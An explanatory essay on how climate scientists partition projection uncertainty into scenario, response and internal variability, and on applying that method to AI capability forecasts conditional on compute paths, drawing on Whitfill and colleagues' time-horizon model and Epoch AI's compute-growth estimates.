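# Scenario-conditional AI forecasts and the sources of their uncertainty, compared with climate projections

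## How climate science makes conditional projections and divides their uncertainty

A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else happens first. Climate scientists make such forecasts when they estimate how much the planet would warm under a given course of greenhouse gas emissions. They do not claim to know how much people will emit, so they pick several courses of emissions, run the same computer models of the climate on each, and report the warming for each one separately. They can then ask how much of the spread in the results comes from the choice of emissions, how much from differences between the climate models, and how much from natural variation in the climate.

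Artificial intelligence (AI) may suit the same approach. The computing power that companies buy to develop AI systems plays a role somewhat like that of emissions, since it depends on money and politics and affects the outcome. How capable the systems become with a given amount of computing power would then correspond to the climate's response. It remains to be asked whether forecasters can make AI forecasts conditional on computing power and investment in the way that climate scientists make warming conditional on emissions, and whether most of the uncertainty would lie in the inputs, the response to them, or chance. The answers depend heavily on details of the climate method that are usually left out of one-line summaries.

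### Projections and predictions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) distinguishes climate predictions from climate projections in the glossary to its Sixth Assessment Report. A prediction is an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state over a season, a few years or a decade. A projection is the climate's simulated response to a scenario of future emissions, and it depends on assumptions about society and technology that may turn out to be false.

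The distinction between projections and predictions determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose a climate model projects 4 °C of warming under high emissions, but the world cuts its emissions and warms by only 2 °C. A prediction of 4 °C would have failed, but the projection has not, because the high emissions it assumed never happened.

Some fixed terms are useful here. A *scenario* is a specified path of inputs, such as emissions, stated without a claim that it will happen. A *conditional projection* is a statement of what would follow if a given scenario happened. An *unconditional forecast* weighs all the scenarios by their probability and arrives at a single distribution of outcomes:

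P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome | scenario) × P(scenario)

Climate models help estimate the first factor on the right. The second factor is how likely people are to follow each path, which someone has to judge because physics can't determine it.

### The emissions scenarios

Most of the scenarios in use come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments on shared inputs. Phase 3 (CMIP3) took its scenarios from the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Phase 5 (CMIP5) used the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which are labelled by the change in the planet's energy balance towards the end of the century, so RCP8.5 means a change of 8.5 watts per square metre. Phase 6 (CMIP6) used the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which start from storylines about population, economic growth and technology. SSP5-8.5,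 for example, combines the fifth storyline with the 8.5-watt level.

The newest set belongs to phase 7. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe seven scenarios and name them after the course of emissions:

- High: emissions as high as the designers judge plausible, after governments roll back present climate policies.
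- High-to-Low: roughly the same course at first, then strong cuts in the second half of the century, with net zero carbon dioxide by 2100.
- Medium: current policies and trends continue.
- Medium-to-Low: a delayed effort that reaches net zero by the end of the century.
- Low: warming likely stays below 2 °C.
- Very Low: warming stays as close to 1.5 °C as the designers think feasible.
- Low-to-Negative: warming overshoots 1.5 °C by more, and net negative emissions then bring it back down.

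In preliminary runs of a simple climate model, warming in 2100 ranges from about 1.5 °C to almost 3.5 °C above the 1850–1900 level, a narrower range than in phase 6. Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to the seven scenarios, a choice that other researchers dispute. Most of the planned runs will use carbon dioxide emissions as input, rather than the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air.

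The modelling teams built the new scenarios on various SSPs, mainly because those came with ready-made data. The storylines are only illustrative, because many different histories of population, wealth and technology could lead to much the same emissions. Climate models take emissions and land use as inputs, so climate scientists can leave the study of what drives them to others. An AI forecaster who wants to copy the method has to find similar inputs that can be specified without modelling their causes.

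In phase 6, the work from the first scenario data to the final climate runs lasted from 2015 to 2020, so several of the projected years had already passed when the results came out. A five-year delay is tolerable for a projection that ends in 2100, but it would take up most of the period covered by a forecast that ends in 2032.

### Two ways to repeat a run

A single run of a climate model under one scenario produces a jagged line of temperatures, and nobody can tell from that line alone which bumps come from emissions and which from chance. Climate scientists separate the two by repeating the runs.

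Climate scientists can compare different models under the same emissions. The models project different amounts of warming because modelling centres build and tune them differently. A collection of these models is called a multi-model ensemble. The CMIP archives are ensembles of opportunity, meaning they contain whatever models the participating groups had. These models were not sampled from all possible climate models, and some are not independent of one another.

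Climate scientists can also keep the model and change its starting point. The climate is chaotic, so a tiny difference in the initial state grows until two runs no longer have their warm and cool years at the same time. In *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) used ensembles of 16 to 100 such runs, each ensemble from a single model under a single scenario. The average of the runs gives the *forced response*, the change caused by emissions and other outside influences. The scatter of the runs around that average gives the model's natural fluctuations.

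The two sorts of repetition correspond to two sources of uncertainty, and the choice of emissions adds another:

- *Scenario uncertainty* is the spread that comes from not knowing which path the inputs will take.
- *Response uncertainty* is the spread between accounts of how the outcome responds to the same inputs. Climate papers mostly call it model uncertainty, a name that would cause endless trouble in a comparison with AI, where a "model" is also the product.
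- *Internal variability* is the spread that remains when both the inputs and the response are known.

Error in measuring the outcome itself, *measurement uncertainty*, is a separate matter. A badly sited thermometer does not change the temperature.

The sources also differ in whether they can be reduced. Lehner and colleagues describe response uncertainty as reducible in principle, since it reflects imperfections in the models, though progress has been slow. Internal variability is irreducible once the information in the starting state has faded, which takes a few years at most in the atmosphere. Climate scientists cannot reduce scenario uncertainty, because it concerns what people will decide. The archives also contain parameter uncertainty, which arises because a single model would respond differently under different parameter settings. In the archives, this uncertainty is mixed in with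 the differences between models and cannot be isolated.

### The partition into three variances

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, wanted to know how much of the uncertainty better climate science could remove. They used one run for each combination of 15 CMIP3 climate models and three emissions scenarios (high, medium and low), 45 runs in all. With only one run per combination, they could not average out the chance fluctuations, so they had to estimate the forced response by smoothing.

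1. To each run they fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial in time, over the years 1950 to 2099. The curve, x, stands for the forced response. The leftover wiggle around it, ε, stands for internal variability.
2. They computed the variance of the leftovers for each model and averaged it over the models. This is I, and they assumed that it stays constant through the century.
3. For a given year and a given scenario, they computed the variance of the 15 curves around their mean. They did this for each scenario and averaged the three results. This is M, the response uncertainty.
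4. For the same year, they averaged the curves within each scenario, which left three numbers, one per scenario. The variance of those three numbers is S, the scenario uncertainty.

Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions*, wrote the same quantities out as formulas. With Nₘ climate models, Nₛ scenarios and Nₜ years, and with a bar for an average over whatever index is missing:

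I = (1 / NₘNₛNₜ) Σ ε(m,s,t)²

M(t) = (1 / NₘNₛ) Σ [x(m,s,t) − x̄(s,t)]²

S(t) = (1 / Nₛ) Σ [x̄(s,t) − x̄(t)]²

T(t) = M(t) + I + S(t)

T is the total variance. A source's *variance share* is its variance divided by T at a given date, so the share for response uncertainty is M/T. Hawkins and Sutton also gave more weight to climate models that reproduced the warming observed up to 2000. The formulas above omit these weights, which made little difference to the results.

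The shares are shares of variance, which is in squared degrees, so they overstate how much reducing one source of uncertainty would narrow the error bar in degrees. If a source accounts for half of the variance and research eliminates it completely, the standard deviation falls by only about 29%. The shares also describe only the spread of the projections, and Hawkins and Sutton said explicitly that they had not measured the variance of the models' errors against observations. Fifteen climate models that share a mistake would give a small M and still be wrong. Partly for that reason, Hawkins and Sutton thought that each of their estimates was probably a lower limit.

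### A worked example with two models and two paths

This worked example uses two invented climate models, A and B, a low and a high emissions path, and a constant internal variability of I = 0.01 °C². The forced warming, in °C, is as follows.

| | Low path, A | Low path, B | High path, A | High path, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near term | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Late century | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

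In the near term, the two models lie 0.1 °C either side of their mean on each path, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01 on both paths, and M = 0.01. The means of the two paths are 0.30 and 0.35 °C, each 0.025 °C from the midpoint, so S = 0.025² = 0.000625. Adding the internal variance of 0.01 gives a total of 0.020625. Scenario uncertainty makes up about 3% of this total, and response uncertainty and internal variability make up about 48% each.

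By late century the models lie 0.5 °C either side of their mean on the low path and 1.0 °C on the high path. The variances within the paths are therefore 0.25 and 1.0, which average to M = 0.625. The path means are now 2.0 and 4.0 °C, so the variance between them is S = 1.0. With I still at 0.01, the total variance is 1.635, of which scenario uncertainty makes up 61%, response uncertainty 38% and internal variability about 1%.

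Internal variability's share fell sharply because the other two sources grew, not because it shrank, and the same happens in real climate projections. Hawkins and Sutton also used fractional uncertainty, which is 1.65 √T (half the width of a 90% range) divided by the mean warming. In the example, the total variance grows almost eightyfold, but the fractional uncertainty falls slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70, because the mean warming also grows. This mean needs careful handling because it is an average over scenarios. Lehner and colleagues point out that when scenarios have no probabilities, their average is no more likely to come true than any one of them.

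With so few cases, the shares depend on how variance is defined. The formulas divide by the number of cases, N. A statistician who treats the two models as a sample from a wider population would divide by N − 1 instead, which doubles M and S here and leaves I unchanged. The near-term shares then become 64% for response uncertainty, 32% for internal variability and 4% for scenario uncertainty. The choice of divisor hardly matters with 15 climate models, but most social or technological questions have only a handful of accounts, and there it can determine which source looks largest.

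### Why the sum is an approximation

The formula T = M + I + S assumes that the three sources of uncertainty are independent. Hawkins and Sutton stated this assumption, but it is not quite true. In the late-century example, model B is 1 °C warmer than model A on the low-emissions path and 2 °C warmer on the high-emissions path. The gap between the models depends on emissions, so part of M comes from the interaction between model and scenario.

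Yip and colleagues isolated that piece with a standard statistical tool, the analysis of variance. They wrote the temperature in each run as a sum of five terms:

x = overall mean + model effect + scenario effect + interaction + noise

The interaction is the part of a projection that the separate effects of model and path don't explain. In the example, the overall mean is 3.0 °C. Model A averages 0.75 °C below it, and the low path averages 1.0 °C below it. Subtracting both from the mean gives 1.25 °C for model A on the low path, but the model projects 1.5 °C, so the interaction is 0.25 °C. The other three combinations also differ from their expected values by 0.25 °C, either above or below. The variance of the interaction is therefore 0.0625, and the old M of 0.625 splits into 0.5625 for differences between the models that hold on both paths and 0.0625 for differences that depend on the path.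 Those are 34% and 4% of the total. In the near-term case, the gap between the models is 0.2 °C on both paths, so there is no interaction.

Yip and colleagues' real data came from seven climate models, each run twice under each of three scenarios. The interaction variance grew from under 0.001 to 0.025 °C² over the century and ended larger than internal variability. Its share of the total settled at about 5% after two decades. They thought the interaction most likely arose because the models treat the same emissions differently, but two models that treat emissions identically would still produce an interaction if one were more sensitive than the other.

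Five per cent is small enough for climate scientists to use the simple sum, but the same may not hold in other fields. Interaction is large when the response multiplies the input instead of adding to it. The late-century example has this form, because model B warms five thirds as much as model A on either path. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the models is the same on both paths, so the interaction vanishes. The logarithm is probably the better scale for partitioning uncertainty in an outcome that grows by repeated doubling, as some measures of AI capability do, though the shares may differ from those on the original scale.

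The results also depend on which runs are included. The statistician Northrop repeated the analysis for all 97,200 possible choices of two runs per model and scenario. Yip, Ferro and colleagues acknowledged in *Reply to "Comments on 'A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty'"* that his analysis clearly showed this dependence.

### Which source is largest, and when

Hawkins and Sutton found that for the next decade or two, internal variability and response uncertainty make up most of the uncertainty about regional temperature. Scenario uncertainty contributes very little when the target date is less than about 30 years after the forecast. The emissions paths start from the same place, and the climate reacts to a change in emissions with a delay, so in their data the three scenarios gave nearly identical warming until around 2025. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty was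 the largest source over much of the globe, but response uncertainty was still larger at high latitudes, where the models treat the feedbacks differently.

Eleven years later, Lehner and colleagues could check this using seven large ensembles, each from a different climate model, along with 28 models from CMIP5 and 21 from CMIP6. With the large ensembles, they no longer needed a fitted curve. They calculated M as the variance across the seven ensemble averages, and I as the variance across the runs within an ensemble, averaged over the seven. They took S from CMIP5 because few of the large ensembles covered more than one scenario.

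For global mean temperature, the earlier findings still held, and the large ensembles and the CMIP5 models gave closely matching results. Internal variability matters at the start, response uncertainty grows to dominate the first half of the century, and scenario uncertainty becomes the largest source by about 2050.

The sizes of the shares were much less stable than their order. For local temperatures, averaged over the globe, scenario uncertainty had the following shares of the variance in the two generations of models:

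| Decade | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 31% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 74% | 54% |

The range of emissions scenarios was similar by design, so uncertainty about emissions cannot explain the gap. Lehner and colleagues give two reasons for it. The CMIP6 models differ more among themselves in how strongly they warm, which raises M and lowers every other share. The historical part of the runs also ends in 2005 in CMIP5 but in 2014 in CMIP6, so by any given decade the CMIP5 scenarios have had nine more years to diverge. A variance share therefore depends on the models, the scenarios and the starting date, which is why the 65% share for scenario uncertainty in the 2040s is different in the second column.

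The split also depends on how M is computed. Lehner and colleagues calculated it from the highest-emissions scenario alone, and noted that climate models typically differ slightly less under weaker emissions. In the late-century worked example, their rule would raise M from 0.625 to 1.0, so model and scenario uncertainty would each account for about 50%, whereas scenario uncertainty was clearly larger before. The example exaggerates this effect because its models differ far more on the high path. Under their rule, M + S would also come to 2.0, which is more than the actual variance of the four warming figures, 1.625.

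Past observations can reduce response uncertainty (M). When Lehner and colleagues gave less weight to models whose warming from 1981 to 2014 did not match observations, M fell at first in both model generations, and fell more in CMIP6. This works because models that warmed quickly over the recent past tend to warm the most by 2100. Lehner and colleagues did not adjust scenario uncertainty or internal variability.

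The sources of uncertainty rank differently for precipitation, especially in individual regions. The global average behaves roughly like temperature, except that in CMIP6 response uncertainty is the largest source for the entire century and still accounts for more than 60% of the total in the last decade. Regionally, internal variability dominates everywhere in the first decade and remains important in the fourth, and in most places scenario uncertainty never becomes important. For winter precipitation near Seattle, internal variability makes up over 70% of the uncertainty even at the end of the century. Hawkins and Sutton had already reported on a poster that, over the next decade, internal variability accounts for about half of the uncertainty in temperature in most regions, but for 60–85% of the uncertainty in June–August precipitation. The leading source of uncertainty therefore depends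 on the quantity being projected, even under the same emissions paths, and there is no reason to expect a single leading source for AI forecasts either.

### How far the smoothing can mislead

Lehner and colleagues also tested the fitted curve. They took a large ensemble from one climate model, treated each run as if it came from a different model, and applied the polynomial method. All the runs share the same true response, so the method should return a response uncertainty of zero. Any uncertainty above zero was chance fluctuation wrongly counted as response.

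For global temperature, this bias peaked at about 10% of the total uncertainty around 2020 (between 8% and 20%, depending on the model) and fell below 5% by 2040. Lehner and colleagues summarise the potential bias at global scale as generally under 20%, though for global precipitation it peaked at about 25%. The bias was larger at regional scale, reaching between 10% and 50% at its peak for temperature over the British Isles. Using many models partly offsets the bias because the errors in individual curves average out, which is why the 2009 global results held up so well.

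Estimates of internal variability are also uncertain, because climate models differ in the size of their natural fluctuations. For global temperature at the beginning of the century, its share of the total uncertainty varies by almost 50 percentage points depending on which model supplies the estimate, even with dozens of runs per model. When only one run exists, as with the actual history of a technology, separating trend from chance requires an assumption about how smooth the trend is.

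### Candidate counterparts in AI

Applying this method to AI forecasts requires a few terms. *Compute* is the computing power used to develop and run AI systems. A *compute path* gives, year by year, the computing power used to develop them, or the spending on it. The forecast outcome could be a *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate (50% unless another is given), measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a result that took nine units two years ago takes one unit now.

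With these terms the mapping might look as follows. Every row is a proposal, and each has a weak point.

| Climate | Candidate in AI | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Warming, the outcome | Time horizon, or a score on a set of tests | Measurement uncertainty may be much larger than for temperature |
| Emissions path | Compute path | Spending may depend on how well AI is doing |
| Climate response | Capability reached for a given compute path | No shared physics, and few independent accounts to compare |
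| Internal variability | Differences in outcome with the same compute and the same response, such as luck in training or in the timing of discoveries | Nobody can rerun the history of the field |

The weak point in the emissions row concerns what economists call an *endogenous input*, one that depends on the outcome being forecast. Climate projections also have this feedback loop in principle, since people might emit different amounts in a hotter world. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the CMIP7 scenarios, exclude it by asking the teams that write the emissions paths to leave out any effect of climate change on society.

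Algorithmic progress doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. A forecaster can treat it as part of the response, so that the scenario specifies only a compute path and disagreement about algorithms adds to M. Or the scenario can specify paths for both compute and algorithms, so that the disagreement adds to S. This choice wouldn't change the total uncertainty, but it might change which source is largest.

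## The view that compute paths drive progress and forecasts should be conditional on them

A carbon tax or a recession affects a climate model's projections only through emissions and land use. Some AI forecasters think compute plays a similar role in AI progress. In their view, better algorithms and more data also matter, but developers need compute to find the algorithms and use the data. Algorithmic progress, which is otherwise hard to classify as part of the scenario or part of the response to it, then counts as part of the response, and a forecaster can define a scenario by its compute path alone.

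### Why compute rather than algorithms or data

*AI in 2030*, a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues for this view at length. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, commissioned the study. It starts from the growth in training compute, which has been 4–5x a year since 2010. If compute keeps growing 4x a year for five years, the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of writing. The chips and buildings for such a model would cost about $200 billion.

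Epoch AI argues that algorithmic progress is also tied to compute, because the most important innovations have been general methods for using more of it, and researchers seem to need compute to develop new ones. It still calls this a key uncertainty, since capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the bottleneck. It is less worried about data, because it expects public text and other material to last for at least a few more years, and developers can increasingly use compute to generate training data.

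The study predicts capabilities from compute by extrapolating scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Once scores on a benchmark start to rise with scale, they tend to keep rising predictably. The method can't predict when AI will start to improve at tasks where it has shown no progress, so Epoch AI declines to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task. One of its examples of such a task was proving a substantive new theorem unaided. By November 2026, however, Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* listed mathematics among the disciplines where AI was already having a big impact.

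Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, complicate the compute view. Developers could already use extra compute when a model answers, but a new way of training models with rewards made using it far more effective, and scores on several benchmarks jumped. Epoch AI points out that many researchers had expected something similar, and that the training worked only once models were large enough. It also concedes that breakthroughs like this are inherently hard to predict. In the climate partition, such breakthroughs add to response uncertainty because they change what a given amount of compute achieves.

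The study lists several things that could break the trend. Investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy would change the compute path, while automation of AI research would change how progress responds to compute.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also makes conditional projections, using three scenarios in which the largest computing cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion. It projects 61, 235 and 528 notable models above 10²⁶ training operations, respectively. Within each scenario, an 80% interval covers uncertainty in inputs that the scenarios share, such as the price-performance of chips. This layout resembles that of a climate projection, though the scenarios also vary how many models developers train, so the gap between 61 and 528 isn't due to investment alone. The projections count large training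 runs regardless of how capable the resulting models are, so a forecast of capability needs another step.

### Deriving the link from compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply that step for one measure of capability, the 50% time horizon on software tasks. The measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents and employs Becker. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and research compute also grew exponentially over roughly the same years. Whitfill and colleagues ask what would happen to the time horizon if compute growth slowed.

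Their model has four quantities:

- Y is the time horizon.
- C is training compute, which goes into the runs that produce finished models.
- E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas.
- A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, the same training compute does the work of twice as much.

The product AC is *effective compute*. Growth rates below are yearly changes in the natural logarithm, so compute that grows 4x a year has a growth rate of ln 4, or 1.39. Half that rate is 0.69, or 2x a year.

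The first assumption is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, through some smooth function F:

Y = F(AC)

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. At this stage γ could still change as effective compute grows.

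The second assumption concerns where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones's work on how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with β and λ both positive

Dividing both sides by A shows what it implies:

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experimental compute (E) speeds up algorithmic progress, but progress slows as algorithm quality (A) improves, because each further proportional gain is harder to find. If E stayed constant, the growth rate of A would fall towards zero.

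The growth rate of A holds steady only when the top and bottom of that fraction grow at the same pace. The top grows at λ times the growth of E, and the bottom at β times the growth of A. Setting them equal gives the steady state:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The growth of A tends to return to its steady-state rate. If A grows faster than that, the denominator of the fraction grows faster than the numerator, and A's growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months if compute keeps growing as fast as it has. With λ = 1, for example, half of any gap would close in about six months if experimental compute quadrupled every year, and in about a year if it doubled every year.

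Substituting the steady state into the equation for Y removes the algorithms from view:

growth of Y = γ × [growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E]

The last assumption is that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, R = C + E. All three then grow at the same rate, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

### Why the elasticity has to be constant

The final equation describes proportional growth only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer from the historical record that it is. The time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates, so the ratio of those rates was constant. With λ/β fixed, γ must have been constant too.

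A constant elasticity in turn determines the shape of F. If the slope of ln F against ln(AC) equals γ everywhere, then ln F is a straight line in ln(AC), and

F(AC) = k × (AC)^γ

This relationship is a power law, the only kind of function with constant elasticity. If the time horizon rose with the logarithm of effective compute, for instance, the elasticity would be 1/ln(AC), which shrinks as effective compute grows. Under a power law with γ = 0.454, ten times the effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8, whether the horizon starts at a minute or a week.

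Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that a power law that fits 2019–2025 is not guaranteed to continue. They think it is reasonable to expect that it will, because F has looked like a power law over many orders of magnitude. If it does continue, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

### The formula in numbers

Whitfill and colleagues give γ as about 0.454 and cite an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The factor γ(1 + λ/β) is therefore 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.885.

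| Yearly growth of research compute | Growth rate of compute | Growth rate of time horizon | Doubling time of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.386 | 1.227 | 6.8 months |
| 3x | 1.099 | 0.973 | 8.6 months |
| 2x | 0.693 | 0.614 | 13.6 months |

The first row is close to the seven-month doubling time that METR measured, which is mildly encouraging because the elasticity comes from a separate set of models. The faster growth of time horizons since 2024 is a harder test of proportionality.

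Past trends alone can't show that compute caused the algorithmic progress, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a constant ratio. In the 4x row, the steady state makes algorithms improve by 4^0.95, or about 3.7x a year. The historical record would look the same if algorithms improved at that rate whatever the compute budget. But in that case, if compute growth fell to 2x a year, the time horizon would double every 9.1 months instead of every 13.6. Much of the predicted slowdown comes from the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute.

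Whitfill and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix, where algorithmic progress depends on both experimental compute and the number of researchers. They give researchers a weight of 0.67 and use Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year. They roughly calculate that halving compute growth would then slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. (Their values give 43% if compute initially grows 4x a year.) The result changes little because staff grows more slowly than compute, so compute accounts for most of the growth. If a shortage of money slowed the growth of staff and compute equally, the time horizon's growth would slow in exact proportion.

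Neither version allows for what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research and speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. They say their model is accurate only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

### A test on two families of models

Researchers can test whether the elasticity is constant without waiting for a slowdown. If it is, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models that use the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for different algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues looked for this pattern in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in size.

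They estimated most of the time horizons indirectly, from benchmark scores. They also ran METR's own tasks on Llama, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those measurements less weight. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points while letting each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels. The lines flattened somewhat at the top.

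The flattening may have come from Meta training all the Llama models on the same body of text, so that the ratio of data to model size fell as the models grew. The developers of the models in METR's sample probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that, according to a published formula, could have reached the same training loss, which raised the R² to 0.949.

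They describe the result as broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, which seems right. The straight line holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But the 30 points come from only two families, and the same models appear on several benchmarks, so they amount to far fewer than 30 independent pieces of evidence. The test also bears only on F, because comparing models with the same algorithms can't show whether more experimental compute produces better algorithms.

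The same elasticity, γ, can be used to estimate algorithmic progress. Dividing the growth rate of the time horizon by γ gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves the contribution of algorithms. That contribution is about 3.5x a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by about 71% each year. This estimate agrees with an earlier one based on other data, but its 95% interval is roughly 2x to 37x.

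### Projected dates under a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues forecast time-horizon growth by multiplying future compute growth by the ratio of past time-horizon growth to past compute growth, so they don't need separate values for γ and λ/β. They use OpenAI's past growth because the data on both are best for that company. They reconstructed its research compute for 2018–2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips it used and their prices.

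The compute path follows OpenAI's spending projection to 2030, reported by *The Information* in September 2025. After 2030, spending continues to grow at the 2029–2030 rate. Computing power per dollar improves at its historical pace throughout. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems then reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, they reach the one-month horizon seven years later than they would on the old trend.

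The delay is longer at 80% because the slowdown delays later milestones more. If growth halves in 2028, progress after that takes twice as long, so a milestone that the old trend would reach in 2029 slips by one year, and one due in 2032 slips by four. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given date, so it has further to grow during the slow period before it reaches one month.

These dates are a conditional projection, so they wouldn't be wrong merely because OpenAI spent twice as much as it planned. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative and have released a web application that converts any compute path a user enters into a time-horizon path. They don't provide the equivalent of a multi-model ensemble, which would run several models of how the time horizon responds to compute on the same compute path.

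Some flattening remained in the data even after the adjustment, so in an appendix Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve whose elasticity declines as compute grows. It fits slightly better than the power law, with an R² of 0.972, but the two curves are hard to tell apart on the available data. With the second curve, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years, compared with two years under the power law. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that their main delay estimates are a lower bound if returns to compute diminish, and an upper bound if returns increase.

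### Why larger computing projects take longer

OpenAI's plan is one reason to expect slower growth in compute. Epoch AI has a more general one, which rests on build times, the time it takes to get new computing capacity into use. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because the returns are uncertain and the cost is enormous. They will probably expand in steps of about 10x and check the returns after each. But each step takes longer than the last, because larger projects run into slower constraints:

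| Scale of a developer's investment in compute | What it has to do | Estimated build time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

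Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this stock was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would be built around 2030. But Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to build times. Because these delays accumulate from one step to the next, they move the date to around 2035.

This could be wrong in several ways, most of which Epoch AI lists. Investors might learn to judge returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for products. Build times could also shrink, as when the company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, which would typically take one to two years. Epoch AI says the effect could be half as large as it estimates, but it is confident of the direction.

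The argument applies to a developer's total stock of compute. Epoch AI expects that developers could keep training compute growing at 5x a year for another year or two by moving compute from other uses into training. This would violate the assumption of constant shares in Whitfill and colleagues' formula. Suppose that training takes a tenth of research compute, as they assume in their declining-elasticity version, and that total research compute grows 2.2x in a year while training compute grows 5x. With γ = 0.454 and λ/β = 0.95, the time horizon would double in about 8 months, compared with about 12 under constant shares. The shift couldn't last, because training would soon take up most of the total.

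### How compute has grown since

Build times haven't visibly slowed the largest sites so far. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic and concluded that financing was also unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading developers.

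Worldwide growth is slower. According to Epoch AI's October 2026 figure, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly 6x. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

These figures cover only new capacity. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. If additions keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the total will eventually settle at 2.5x too. It may already be close, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives 2.6x for the year to late 2026.

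Leading developers have been able to grow their compute faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) traces OpenAI's data-centre capacity from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9 gigawatts over the next two years. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about 4x a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together still had only 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and grew 4x a year while the world total grew 3x, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Continuing to grow 4x a year would then require capital spending on AI to more than double annually, which Epoch AI thought feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

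Spending grew at about that pace in the third quarter of 2026, when Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital expenditures, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI. Four of the five now spend more than their operations bring in, so they need outside money to continue. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. The third-quarter rate is already about $920 billion a year, so spending would no longer be doubling unless the 2027 total were far above $1 trillion.

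### OpenAI's revised plans

The spending projection behind the 2033 date is also out of date. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a commitment to spend $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. In February 2026 the target was roughly $600 billion through 2030, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*. By July it was about $750 billion, according to a person with knowledge of the projections cited in Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*.

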